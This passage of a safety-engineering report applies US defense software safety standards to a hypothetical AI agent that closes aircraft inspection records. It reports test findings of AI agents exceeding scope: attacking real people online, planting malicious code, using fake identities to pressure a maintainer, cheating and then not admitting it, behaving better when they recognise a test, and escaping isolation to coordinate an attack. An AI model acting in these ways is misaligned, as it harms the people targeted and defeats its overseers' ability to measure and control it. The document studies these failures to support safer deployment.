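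Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what an assessor may reasonably believe after a clean record. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A long clean record therefore supports confidence only about a much shorter period, since the chance of an equally long clean period is one half. If the inspection agent makes no false closures in its first year, such an assessor should put the chance of 19 more such years at about 5 percent.

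The argument also applies to the inspection agent, even though its behavior only has to be uncommon because the barriers reduce the risk further. The "one in a billion" figure was calculated by multiplying separate rates, and nobody has observed it. Butler and Finelli also examined the hope that engineers could reach very low rates by combining several versions of a program, written by separate teams. The calculation works only if the versions fail independently. Experiments had shown that they often don't, and confirming independence would itself take an infeasible amount of testing. Similarly, the operator can measure failure rates of one in 100 or one in 10,000 for the agent and its inspectors individually, but can't run enough trials to confirm that they fail together as rarely as the product implies.

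The operator could narrow the gap by running the agent alongside the clerks for a year without letting its closures count. This would give 100,000 closures under real conditions, including about 5,000 from surges. At the illustrative rates, the agent would make about 60 false closures, some 50 of them in surges, so the concentration in surges would be clear. The comparison still depends on knowing which checks the mechanics actually did. If a mechanic signs for a check he skipped and both the clerk and the agent believe him, the operator would record the closure as correct.

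### Measured rates and their conditions

Testers have begun to publish rates for real agents. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it.

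Ten in 122 is 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 4 to 15 percent. But the pooled figure doesn't describe any one of the models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

For an engineer choosing Mythos 5, the relevant interval is in the first row, roughly 10 to 36 percent. The 44 clean runs from the other five models don't show that any one of them is safe, since they rule out only a pooled rate above 7 percent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than these intervals.

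Interpreting these numbers requires knowing the test conditions. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules, although AISI also observed the behavior in correctly set up runs. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed several systems as out of scope but didn't specify which uses of the open internet were allowed. AISI declines to estimate how likely the behavior is in other settings.

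The test measured one link in the chain, behavior in a tempting situation. At later links, a human maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm, so there were apparently no mishaps. But that result depended largely on one person's vigilance, and AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow. It would be equally wrong for a program to log the 8 percent or zero as the probability of a mishap.

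In September, AISI ran similar tests, this time in a simulation and again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others build on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Among earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often sent a request for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval.

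Other tests of the same model gave different figures. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, cites an AISI evaluation that found a rate of up to 12 percent when it was unclear whether the internet was in scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra is much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol by OpenAI's test, but more than four times as dangerous by AISI's simulation. The tests presented different situations, and a model's tendency to exceed scope depends on the situation.

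AISI's work on cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules, is the closest match for the inspection operator. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports cheating in 12.6 percent of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, that models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and that they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The rates come from hacking exercises, so they can't be used to estimate how often the operator's agent would falsely close an inspection. But the findings on admission suggest that asking the agent whether it really found evidence for every check is a weak barrier, and the operator shouldn't give it much credit in the third link of the chain without measuring how well it works.

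### When a model recognizes a test

A rate measured in testing predicts the rate in service only if the model behaves the same way in both. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). They measured covert actions, in which a model secretly breaks a rule or withholds relevant information. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against such actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

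The models' written reasoning often showed that they recognized an alignment test. When the researchers varied this recognition, covert actions became less common in models that were more aware of a test and more common in models that were less aware. The researchers concluded that recognition might explain part of the improvement.

If an agent recognizes 90 percent of test runs and behaves perfectly in them, but falsely closes 1 percent of the records it takes to be real, the test will show a rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the rate in service. More runs would only measure the 0.1 percent more precisely. The standard formula for a confidence interval doesn't correct for this error, because it makes no allowance for an agent that can recognize a test.

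Recognizing a test can also raise the measured rate. An agent that thinks its target is part of a simulation may attack more freely than it would if the target were a real company. AISI can't yet say when its July agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of the September results. Because recognition can shift the rate either way, an engineer can't correct for it by adding a safety margin in one direction.

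Testers can count how often a model mentions being tested, but this misses recognition that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI revised the documentation for GPT-6 Astra to stress that its measure of such reasoning covers only the model's written chain of thought. For the inspection agent, it is better to make tests hard to distinguish from real work. Testers can use old records in which staff later discovered a gap, since these contain the same kind of untidy notes and photographs as today's uploads, while invented records with one neat omission are much easier to recognize as tests.

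### Copies of one model

Whether runs are independent affects how we calculate likelihood from a test, and it also determines how many aircraft one flaw can affect in service. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they are prone to common-cause failures, in which a single cause defeats several parts at once.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to isolate from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

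If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of joining an attack, about 12 would have joined, and 700 would have been practically impossible. So many joined because their behavior was not independent. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks with no legitimate solution, and they responded by looking for ways to cheat. The agents also influenced one another, because once some had found a shortcut, others read about it, took on parts of the work and recruited more agents.

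The case is limited evidence about identical copies, because the agents came from several models and most of those that OpenAI launched never used the message board. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Still, the incident shows that a thousand agents can't be counted as a thousand separate trials when they share a model, a set of faulty tasks and a communication channel.

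The inspection agents can fail together without communicating. Suppose an update to the model raises the rate of false closures to 1 in 100, and the operator notices after a week. In that week, about 19 of the fleet's 1,900 or so closures would be false, possibly on 19 different aircraft. A worn seal would not cause failures across the fleet in this way. The danger would be greater if the agents could read each other's notes on earlier records, because one agent's remark that a supervisor accepts incomplete lists could lead all of them to submit incomplete lists.

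The probability levels also handle clustered failures poorly. An expected 0.05 crashes over the fleet's life could mean a 5 percent chance of one crash, which is Probable, or a 0.5 percent chance of ten, which is Occasional. The clustered case gets the lower level even though the expected number of crashes is the same, and its severity is no higher because the severity table has nothing above Catastrophic. A program can address this by recording the expected number of mishaps and the largest plausible cluster next to the code.

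### The fallback to words and judgment

Many programs will have no usable rate. The Department of Defense generally prefers "appropriate and representative" data, but considers it "necessary and appropriate" to rely on the verbal descriptions of the levels when such data doesn't exist. A rate from a hacking exercise isn't representative of inspection records, so a program that has only such rates also has to use the descriptions. Someone then has to judge whether a crash is "likely to occur sometime" in an aircraft's life or "unlikely, but possible".

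There is a reasonable case for letting experts estimate likelihood. They know things that a test doesn't measure, such as whether the agent has permission to change due dates or whether inspectors look at the wing fitting for other reasons. They can also judge how closely a published test resembles the operator's situation. Before anyone has chosen a model, expert judgment is the only basis for an estimate, and a recorded estimate can be corrected later.

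The case against rests on the experts' record with this technology. AISI specializes in predicting what advanced models might do, yet it wrote that it "did not anticipate" the extent and severity of its agents' behavior in July. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. A maintenance engineer has less experience with such agents and fewer transcripts to read. Leveson's warning that people underrate what they can't easily imagine applies here too. Experts assessing a seal can draw on decades of experience with similar seals, but those assessing a model released three months ago may be drawing on their impression of its predecessor.

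Judgment is least trustworthy at the lowest probability levels. Nobody has an intuition for the difference between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, but over an aircraft's life, a mishap with the first probability is Remote and one with the second is Improbable. If the mishap is Catastrophic, that difference changes the risk from Serious to Medium. A program would be prudent to let experts choose among the higher levels and to reserve Improbable for cases supported by data or by a barrier that physically prevents the mishap.

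Experts can also give ranges for individual links instead of a level for the whole chain. Suppose the operator's engineers give estimates from 0.002 to 0.05 for the model's rate of false closures in a surge. With the other illustrative values unchanged, the mishap is Remote over one aircraft's life at both ends of the range, and the risk is Serious. Over the fleet's life, the mishap is Probable at the low end and Frequent at the high end, and the risk is High at both. The 25-fold disagreement therefore does not change the risk level, but assessing the fleet instead of one aircraft does.

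## Software control categories and the criticality index

The Department of Defense considers severity and probability alone insufficient for assessing software, so it requires another method for the software's part in a mishap, one that doesn't require estimating how often the software fails. Engineers rate how much authority each software function has, then use a matrix to combine that rating with the severity of the mishap. The result is the software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5 that sets how much analysis and testing the function needs.

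### The five control categories

The software control category is a rating of a software function's authority. It covers the function's autonomy, its power to give commands, and the redundancy that would make up for a fault. Functions in category 1 have the most authority, and those in category 5 have none.

| Category | What the software does | What could prevent a mishap if it errs |
|---|---|---|
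| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause a mishap | No planned means of detecting the error and stepping in |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | Independent safety mechanisms that have time to step in; for a display, the operator's planned response |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that a person or another system must complete, or produces safety-critical information for critical decisions | Several redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition |
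| 4 Influential | Produces safety-related information that an operator uses to make decisions | The operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 No safety impact | Doesn't control such hardware or handle safety-significant information | Not applicable |

An engine controller that can destroy a turbine before anyone could react belongs in category 1. If an independent device has time to cut the fuel, the controller is in category 2. A program that suggests dates for washing the engine might be in category 4, and a payroll program is in category 5.

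Engineers assign a category to each function, so the inspection agent could have one category for marking checks and another for closing records. Because the same weights produce both behaviors, the function with the most authority should determine how thoroughly the engineers examine the model.

### The criticality matrix

| Control category | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
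|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Index 1 | Index 1 | Index 3 | Index 4 |
| 2 | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 |
| 3 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 | Index 4 |
| 4 | Index 3 | Index 4 | Index 4 | Index 4 |
| 5 | Index 5 | Index 5 | Index 5 | Index 5 |

Index 1 requires the most work, including analysis of the code, and index 5 requires none once safety engineers have confirmed that the function doesn't affect safety.

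The matrix looks much like the risk matrix, but it doesn't include likelihood, and Section 4 states that it "is not an assessment of risk". According to the guidance in Appendix B, a low index means that the program must put more resources into examining a design, not that the design is unacceptable. A function with index 4 could go wrong every day, and a mishap from a function with index 1 could be rated Improbable after the additional work.

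In the conference presentation *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, defense consultant Whitford (2015) observed that programs often stop analyzing once they have identified the index. They then label the relevant requirements as safety requirements and test those, which at best amounts to the work for index 3.

### Three configurations of the inspection agent

The operator could give the agent more or less authority. In each of these example configurations, the possible mishap is a crash, so the severity is Catastrophic.

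| Configuration | How it works | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Release staff compare the required checks with the mechanics' signatures and close the record themselves; the agent adds a note on whether the evidence looks complete | 4 | 3 |
| Drafting | The agent marks the checks and prepares the closure, which a clerk must complete; a conventional program compares the signatures and an inspector examines the parts, and either can stop the closure | 3 | 2 |
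| Release | The agent closes the record and lists the aircraft as available for flight two hours later; until then, the signature program can block the release | 2 | 1 |

Placing the release configuration in category 2 takes some interpretation, because that category refers to control over hardware and the agent only changes a database entry. The entry determines whether the aircraft flies, so it is reasonable to treat changing it as control. Removing the two-hour delay and the signature program would put the agent in category 1, but the index would stay at 1. For a Critical mishap, such as a brake failure that puts three people in hospital, the same change would move the index from 2 to 1.

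None of these ratings depends on which model is used. Suppose that when a check is missing, one model closes the record anyway in 1 case in 10 and another in 1 in 100,000. Both models have index 2 in the drafting configuration. If the operator uses the worse model for advice and the better one for release, the better one has index 1 and needs far more analysis. Retraining a model to make fewer false closures doesn't change its index, but adding a clerk who must complete each closure can.

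### Advice about a Catastrophic mishap

Category 4 covers "safety-related" information. The Department of Defense uses that term for Marginal and Negligible mishaps, and "safety-critical" for anything with Catastrophic or Critical consequences. A note about a missing wing-fitting check is safety-critical, so by these definitions the advice configuration doesn't belong in category 4.

The matrix nevertheless assigns index 3 to the combination of category 4 and Catastrophic severity, which suggests that the drafters expected some functions to have both. This is weak evidence, because the matrix also pairs Catastrophic severity with category 5, and the drafters may simply have filled every cell.

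Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), in the Navy-funded symposium paper *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, treat category 3 as the safest possible for software that provides safety-critical information and whose failure could be catastrophic. On this strict view, the advice configuration has index 2 at best. A program that chooses category 4 instead should record its reasons. The best reason would be that the release staff decide from the signatures and would decide just as well without the agent's note.

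The operator's current arrangement is harder to classify. The agent closes the record itself, the release staff see only that it is closed, and one later human check might catch a defect. The information is safety-critical, which rules out category 4. Category 3 requires several independent mechanisms, and the operator has one. The agent doesn't control hardware directly, as it would in category 1. The part of category 2 on displays applies when someone must respond at once with a planned action, but a closed record doesn't prompt anyone to act.

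No category fits software that is the only source of safety-critical advice. Category 2 is the closest, because it includes displays whose failure will "allow, or fail to prevent" a mishap, and it leads to index 1. An engineer who relied only on the words "information used to make decisions" would choose category 4 and index 3. When the wording leaves a choice like this, the engineer should choose the category that gives the software more authority, because understating that authority could leave a dangerous function almost unexamined, while overstating it would only lead to unnecessary analysis.

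### Release staff in a hurry

Even in the advice configuration, the agent's real authority depends on what people do with its notes. The fleet has 100,000 closures a year, or about 274 a day. One person working an eight-hour shift would have about 1 minute and 45 seconds for each record. If comparing a long list with the signatures takes five minutes, the day's records would take about 23 hours, so the operator needs three people at the desk or someone will skip the comparison.

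Release staff who skip the photographs have only the agent's note, which may be fluent and specific. "Photograph 12 shows the left wing fitting with no cracks" reads like an inspection result even if photograph 12 shows something else. The staff still formally make every decision, but by relying on the note they give the agent control that nobody assigned to it, because an aircraft with a missing check now flies whenever the note is wrong.

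The standard gives engineers little help with this. Category 2 mentions the operator's response time, but the wording, that the time available "does not exceed" the time required, must be a mistake for the opposite. An example table in Appendix B rates a software defect by how many independent interlocks or human actions remain to prevent the mishap. The table counts a human action the same as an interlock and has no criterion for how reliably the person performs it.

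Defense safety specialists know about the problem. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) lists failure modes that include operators trusting a system too much or ignoring it. In Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of stakeholders, the warfighter assumes that the AI system is safe and doesn't know that it lacks safety rigor, which makes the warfighter a poor choice as the last check on the system.

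The operator can measure how much the release staff rely on the agent before choosing a category. It could give them 100 records with gaps, without the agent's notes, and give similar staff a comparable set with notes that wrongly call the records complete. If the staff catch 95 gaps without the notes and 40 with them, they are following the agent on more than half of the gaps they would otherwise have caught. The operator should then either give them more time or rate the agent as if it released aircraft itself, which means index 1.

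### Tools that change between sessions

Conventional software usually gains a new interface through an update that engineers review, but an agent may gain one when a supervisor ticks a box. The inspection agent can only read uploads on Monday, but on Tuesday it can also write to the flight schedule, with the same weights and instructions.

The Department of Defense requires a program that brings older software functions into a system of systems to re-evaluate their control categories and check the interfaces for new ways the functions could contribute to a mishap. The requirement was written with older software in mind, but a similar check would suit an agent that is connected to another database, since its control category may no longer fit.

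Rating every possible session is impractical, because 12 tools that a supervisor can switch on or off give 4,096 combinations. The engineers can instead rate the agent as if all 12 were on, which also covers actions that need two tools together. But one rarely used tool for releasing aircraft would then put every session at index 1. The operator could avoid that by moving the tool to a separate agent with its own account, or by fixing the list of tools and requiring a new rating before anyone adds to it.

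The rating should be based on what the agent's tools permit rather than on its instructions. If a conventional program has permission to change due dates but no code to do so, the permission is mostly harmless, whereas an agent with the same permission can write the necessary command itself.

### A checker that uses the same model

The drafting configuration stays in category 3 only while its checks are independent. If the operator replaces both the signature program and the inspector with a second agent that uses the same model, that agent will tend to accept the same almost complete lists as the first, even though a diagram of the system would still show redundancy. The clerk is then the only separate check, so the configuration no longer meets the description of category 3. The prudent choice is category 2, with index 1.

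The 2012 standard doesn't define "independent", so programs have to decide what it means. Appendix B suggests N-version design as one way to add redundancy, and Whitford lists N-version programming among the usual safeguards. But separately written versions of the same software often fail together, and two copies of one model don't count as N-version design because they are the same version.

A model from another developer is better, but it may have been trained on much of the same text, and it would receive the same uploads. If a mechanic attaches a photograph from the wrong aircraft, both models could accept it. The signature program avoids both problems because it contains no model and reads a different source.

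A test with planted gaps can show that two checkers tend to miss the same things. If each misses 5 percent of the gaps and their errors are independent, about 2 or 3 gaps in 1,000 should get past both. If 30 get past both, the checkers share a weakness, and the operator shouldn't count them as two mechanisms. A result near 2 or 3 is less informative, because the test may not include the kind of gap that both would miss.

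### The 2021 symposium paper

Nagy and Sivapragasam presented their paper at the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition research symposium in May 2021, before anyone used language models as agents in the way this report describes. They wanted to know whether the standard's functional hazard analysis still worked for machine learning. They invented a system in which a mission planner sends two robots to deliver hazardous packages to one person. The robots identify the recipient with a trained image-recognition network, and delivery to anyone else is a Catastrophic mishap.

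They found no gap in how the analysis identifies safety-significant functions. The severity, the control category and the index do "not change" when a function uses machine learning. But once a function is assigned index 1, it requires a code analysis that they thought would probably be impossible to complete for a trained function. Their main advice was therefore to reduce the function's authority until it reaches category 3.

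They proposed a score for deciding which functions need this attention. A function gets one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they built it from a sample of a larger population. Any function with at least one point is an "AI Type". A language model qualifies because its training text is a sample of what people might write. The engineers then ask whether conventional code could do the job and why the function needs to be autonomous. They also document whether a person or conventional technology could check its work.

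The advice only partly suits the inspection agent, because a conventional program can check signatures but can't tell whether a photograph shows a crack. Nagy and Sivapragasam acknowledge that the AI may be the only system that reviews the data on which it bases its decisions. In such cases, a person with enough time to examine the data has to do the independent check.

The paper's evidence is limited. The design analysis for the invented system was complete but the implementation was unfinished, so the paper reports no trial in which a lower category improved safety.

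### Later attempts to adapt the scale

An Air Force command drafted a revision F in January 2021, a month before the Department decided to set up the joint working group on the standard. Green quotes the draft's cover letter, which called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking" and noted that software hazard analysis had always assumed deterministic software. The draft was to include a separate criticality matrix and index for AI, both still under development. They could have been the first official replacement for the 2012 categories.

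The draft didn't become a standard, so the 2012 categories very probably still apply to a new contract. Any later revision may cover AI more fully, because the working group includes the Pentagon's digital and AI office, according to DeLuca and Vega.

Individual services have meanwhile worked on their own guidance. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) advises aircraft programs on how to tailor their certification requirements when AI supports a safety-critical function. It relies mainly on the software section of a separate airworthiness handbook.

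The Army's Aviation and Missile Command went closer to the categories themselves. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reported that its safety office had begun to update its software safety regulation for AI. The processes in the regulation include the criteria for a function's control authority. The presentation also sorts AI systems into three levels, each with two parts:

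- At level 1, the AI assists a person, by augmenting what they can do (1A) or by helping them think through a decision (1B).
- At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, either cooperating (2A) or collaborating (2B).
- Level 3 is advanced automation, in which people can override the AI's decisions (3A) or can't (3B).

The office expected to see systems up to 3A. The split between 3A and 3B resembles the line between control categories 2 and 1. The Army's levels describe how people and the AI share the work. They don't include how the model tends to behave or the other safeguards in the system, so the advice configuration would be 1B with or without a signature check.

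### Authority or tendency

The best argument for using authority is that engineers can inspect it. Before anyone chooses a model, they can read the agent's permissions, attempt each forbidden action, and measure how long a person has to cancel a release. Behavior is much harder to check against a standard of correctness. Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the specifications of AI systems are often implicit, and that practical data sets can't cover every possible event. A rating of authority also remains valid when the developer updates the model, and a misleadingly good test result can't improve it.

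Inspecting an agent's permissions can understate its authority when the agent looks for ways around barriers. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had no account there, so a list of its permissions would have shown no authority over that server. Engineers who rate an agent's authority should include every system it can reach over the network, even those for which it has no password.

The objection to classifying software by its authority is that this hides differences in how models behave. In the AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an operator gave both models the same tools and safeguards, they would still have the same software control category and criticality index. A program manager would have to do the same amount of analysis for either model.

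In the slides for their 2021 talk, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards give a reason to take such differences into account. They compare an AI system with a person who has a critical task. Both need the right training, and others should expect each to succeed with a certain likelihood, not every time. They add that the comparison doesn't apply to conventional code. If they are right, leaving likelihood out of the scale matters more for a trained model than it did for the software the drafters had in mind.

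Defenders of the index can reply that it only determines how thoroughly engineers examine the software, and that differences between models should appear in what they find. Under Appendix B, the program does use those results as evidence when it rates the software's contribution to risk. But the reply works only if the required tests measure a model's tendency to close records falsely. It also doesn't explain why a model known to have that tendency should get the same minimum scrutiny as one without it.

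A program can meet both concerns by letting test results add work but never remove it. The tasks for each index are a minimum, so a program may do more without changing the standard's tables. For example, if the agent in the advice configuration falsely reports more than 1 in 1,000 planted gaps as complete, the program could carry out the tasks for index 2 instead of index 3. A good result would leave the work at index 3, because a clean test may be weak evidence of how the agent will handle next month's records or how the next version of the model will behave. In the release configuration, the index is already 1, so the stronger response to a bad result is to remove the agent's authority to release aircraft.

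## Level of rigor tasks for a trained model

Once a software function has a criticality index, engineers look up the analyses and tests it requires. MIL-STD-882E calls these the level of rigor tasks, and the Department of Defense lists them in one line per index:

| Index | Requirements analysis | Architecture analysis | Design analysis | Code analysis | Safety-specific testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
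| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In depth |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In depth |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | In depth |
| 4 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | No | No |

Section 4 refers programs to two handbooks instead of explaining how to carry out these analyses. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes the standard for giving little detail on specific measures for each level of risk, and draws on the safety standard for road vehicles to supply them.

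The most detailed official list of level of rigor tasks is the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018). It numbers the tasks and names who performs each one and what document it should produce. Some tasks, such as the functional hazard analysis, apply at every index, while others depend on the index. For example, engineers must trace safety requirements to hazards at indexes 1 to 4, but they must review the user interface only at indexes 1 and 2. The advice configuration of the inspection agent has index 3, so the guide doesn't require a review of the screen on which release staff read the agent's notes, even though the main danger in that configuration is that staff will trust a fluent note too much.

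### Requirements and architecture

Requirements analysis carries over to a language model almost unchanged. The operator's engineers can write "the agent must not close a record unless there is evidence for every required check" and link it to the hazard in the log. They then have to define evidence. For example, a photograph should show the right part on the right aircraft, and the mechanic should have taken it during this inspection. Under the joint guide, the engineers also choose whether to verify each requirement by inspection, demonstration, analysis or test. All four are practical for the code that receives uploads, but to verify the agent's judgment, engineers have to watch what it does.

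In an architecture analysis, engineers examine the parts of the system and the connections between them. They can confirm that the signature program reads the original list of checks and not the agent's copy, and that the agent's account can't change due dates. They treat the model as a single part. Engineers may know how many layers it has and how they connect, but two models with the same layers and different training can behave quite differently, so engineers can't predict false closures from the model's structure.

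### Design and code

The design of a conventional module describes how the module reaches its results. If a programmer planned to treat a list as complete once 95 percent of the checks had evidence, a reviewer could find that rule and object before anyone wrote the code. No document contains the corresponding rule for a model. The closest documents are the developer's training plan and the operator's written instructions. The instructions are worth reviewing, but a model may not follow them, as GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulation showed.

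Code analysis is harder still. Nagy and Sivapragasam give modified condition/decision coverage as an example of what index 1 requires. Testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a conventional program closes a record when the evidence is complete and the signature is valid, testers need only three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the evidence incomplete, and one with only the signature invalid. The program that runs a language model contains few decisions like this. It mostly multiplies numbers by weights, and a single inspection record can exercise nearly all of its lines. Testers could therefore reach full coverage in a minute without learning what the agent will do with the next record.

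A program could use this as a loophole by analyzing only the code that runs the model, which may be quite short, and reporting the code analysis for index 1 as complete. That analysis would be insufficient because the weights are also software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that instructions determine what conventional software does, while data essentially determine what a trained component does. An analysis without the weights therefore omits the part that determines whether the model closes the record. An honest program would report the code analysis as complete for the surrounding software and incomplete for the model.

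### Safety-specific testing

Of the five kinds of work, only testing examines the tendency directly. Appendix B suggests several forms of it, and most have a use here:

- In functional thread testing, testers follow one function from start to finish, such as a record from the first upload to the release of the aircraft.
- In failure modes and effects testing, they break something on purpose, for instance by removing one photograph.
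- Out-of-bounds testing uses inputs outside the permitted range. That is easy to define for a temperature sensor but not for an agent that accepts any text.
- Full regression testing repeats every earlier test after a change. Every new model version calls for this.

Nagy and Sivapragasam write that exhaustive testing is theoretically possible for some machine-learning designs, but takes so much calculation time that it is almost impossible even for small systems.

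The standard requires in-depth testing at both index 3 and index 1. Index 1 adds the analysis of design and code, the two tasks that reveal least about a model. An operator who moves the agent from advice to release therefore has to do much more work, but nearly all of the extra work concerns the upload code, the database and the signature program. This work is worth doing because faults there can also kill a crew, but the operator learns little more from it about false closures.

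### What a supplier may withhold

The operator probably buys its model from a developer, which may sell access over the internet and keep the weights, the training data and the transcripts of its safety tests to itself. The operator can then only send inputs and read outputs. Appendix B suggests input/output testing for commercial software, so it accounts for products whose internals the buyer can't inspect, but it doesn't exempt them from the other tasks.

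Some developers publish their weights. An operator who downloads a model can keep one version indefinitely and let auditors examine the internals, but may still not learn what the developer trained the model on. The operator also cannot complete the code analysis, so secrecy is not the main obstacle at index 1. Secrecy matters more for the substitutes that a program might offer.

The buyer should ask for access before signing the contract. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities warn that if the statement of work doesn't define the developer's safety tasks and documents, the safety program will probably fall short of the services' requirements. For a model, the statement of work could require notice of every new version, records of how the developer trained the model, and access for an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

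The level of rigor tasks should also include storing the model. Section 4 requires the government to receive the system configuration and the documents that support a risk acceptance, and to keep them for the life of the system. The inspection system will last 20 years, but a supplier may withdraw a hosted model after one or two. An investigator couldn't rerun the agent after a crash with only a version number, so the contract should at least require the supplier to preserve the weights.

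### The default risk rule

The standard has a rule for unfinished work. If the tasks for a function are "unspecified or incomplete", the program records the function's contribution to system risk at a fixed level:

| Index | Risk level if the tasks are unspecified or incomplete |
|---|---|
| 1 | High |
| 2 | Serious |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Low |

The program manager then has to decide, and document, whether to pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the appropriate official can accept that level of risk.

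An index of 1 is the prudent choice for the operator's current arrangement. That index requires code analysis, which nobody can complete for the model, so the model's contribution to risk is High, however rarely the agent errs. The illustrative behavior rates instead gave a Remote likelihood over one aircraft's life and a Serious risk. Section 4 applies both the risk matrix and the default levels when an official accepts a risk, so the official would see both ratings. The higher one should count, because the drafters didn't trust failure rates for software.

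### Rating what the tasks reveal

For a program that does finish its tasks, Appendix B offers example criteria, in its Table B-I, for rating a defect in the software's design or implementation. They depend on the mishap the defect could cause and on what would still stand in the way:

| Risk level | Catastrophic or Critical mishap | Marginal or Negligible mishap |
|---|---|---|
| High | The defect can lead directly to the mishap, or no independent interlock remains | Not applicable |
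| Serious | One independent interlock or human action remains | The defect can lead directly to the mishap |
| Medium | Two remain | The defect contributes and leaves a single point of failure |
| Low | Three remain | Two remain |

Low also covers minor degradation of a safety-critical function, and a requirement that would have reduced safety if the programmers hadn't implemented it safely.

These criteria suit a behavioral tendency in one respect, since an engineer can apply them without knowing a failure rate. In the current arrangement, only the later human check can prevent a false closure from leading to a crash, so the rating is Serious. In the drafting configuration, a clerk, the signature program and an inspector all remain as safeguards, so the rating is Low. If the clerk completes what the agent has prepared without reviewing it, only two safeguards remain, and the rating becomes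 Medium.

The criteria apply to a tendency only if testing has found it and the engineers are willing to call it a defect. They also conflict with the risk matrix at the low end of severity. Under the criteria, a defect that leads directly to a Negligible mishap is Serious, but the matrix never rates a Negligible mishap above Medium. An agent whose worst error causes a bruise would therefore look far more dangerous than it is. Appendix B is guidance, so a program can correct this without formal approval.

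### A usable rule or a standing waiver

The default rule makes the standard usable without probabilities. A program can go from severity and authority to an index, from the index to a list of tasks, and from unfinished tasks to a risk level, without estimating how often the agent errs. The rule also puts the burden on those who want to deploy the agent. If they know little about it, the rating is high, and a manager has to put in writing what to do about that. Without such a rule, a program could easily accept a good score on a performance test in place of the analysis.

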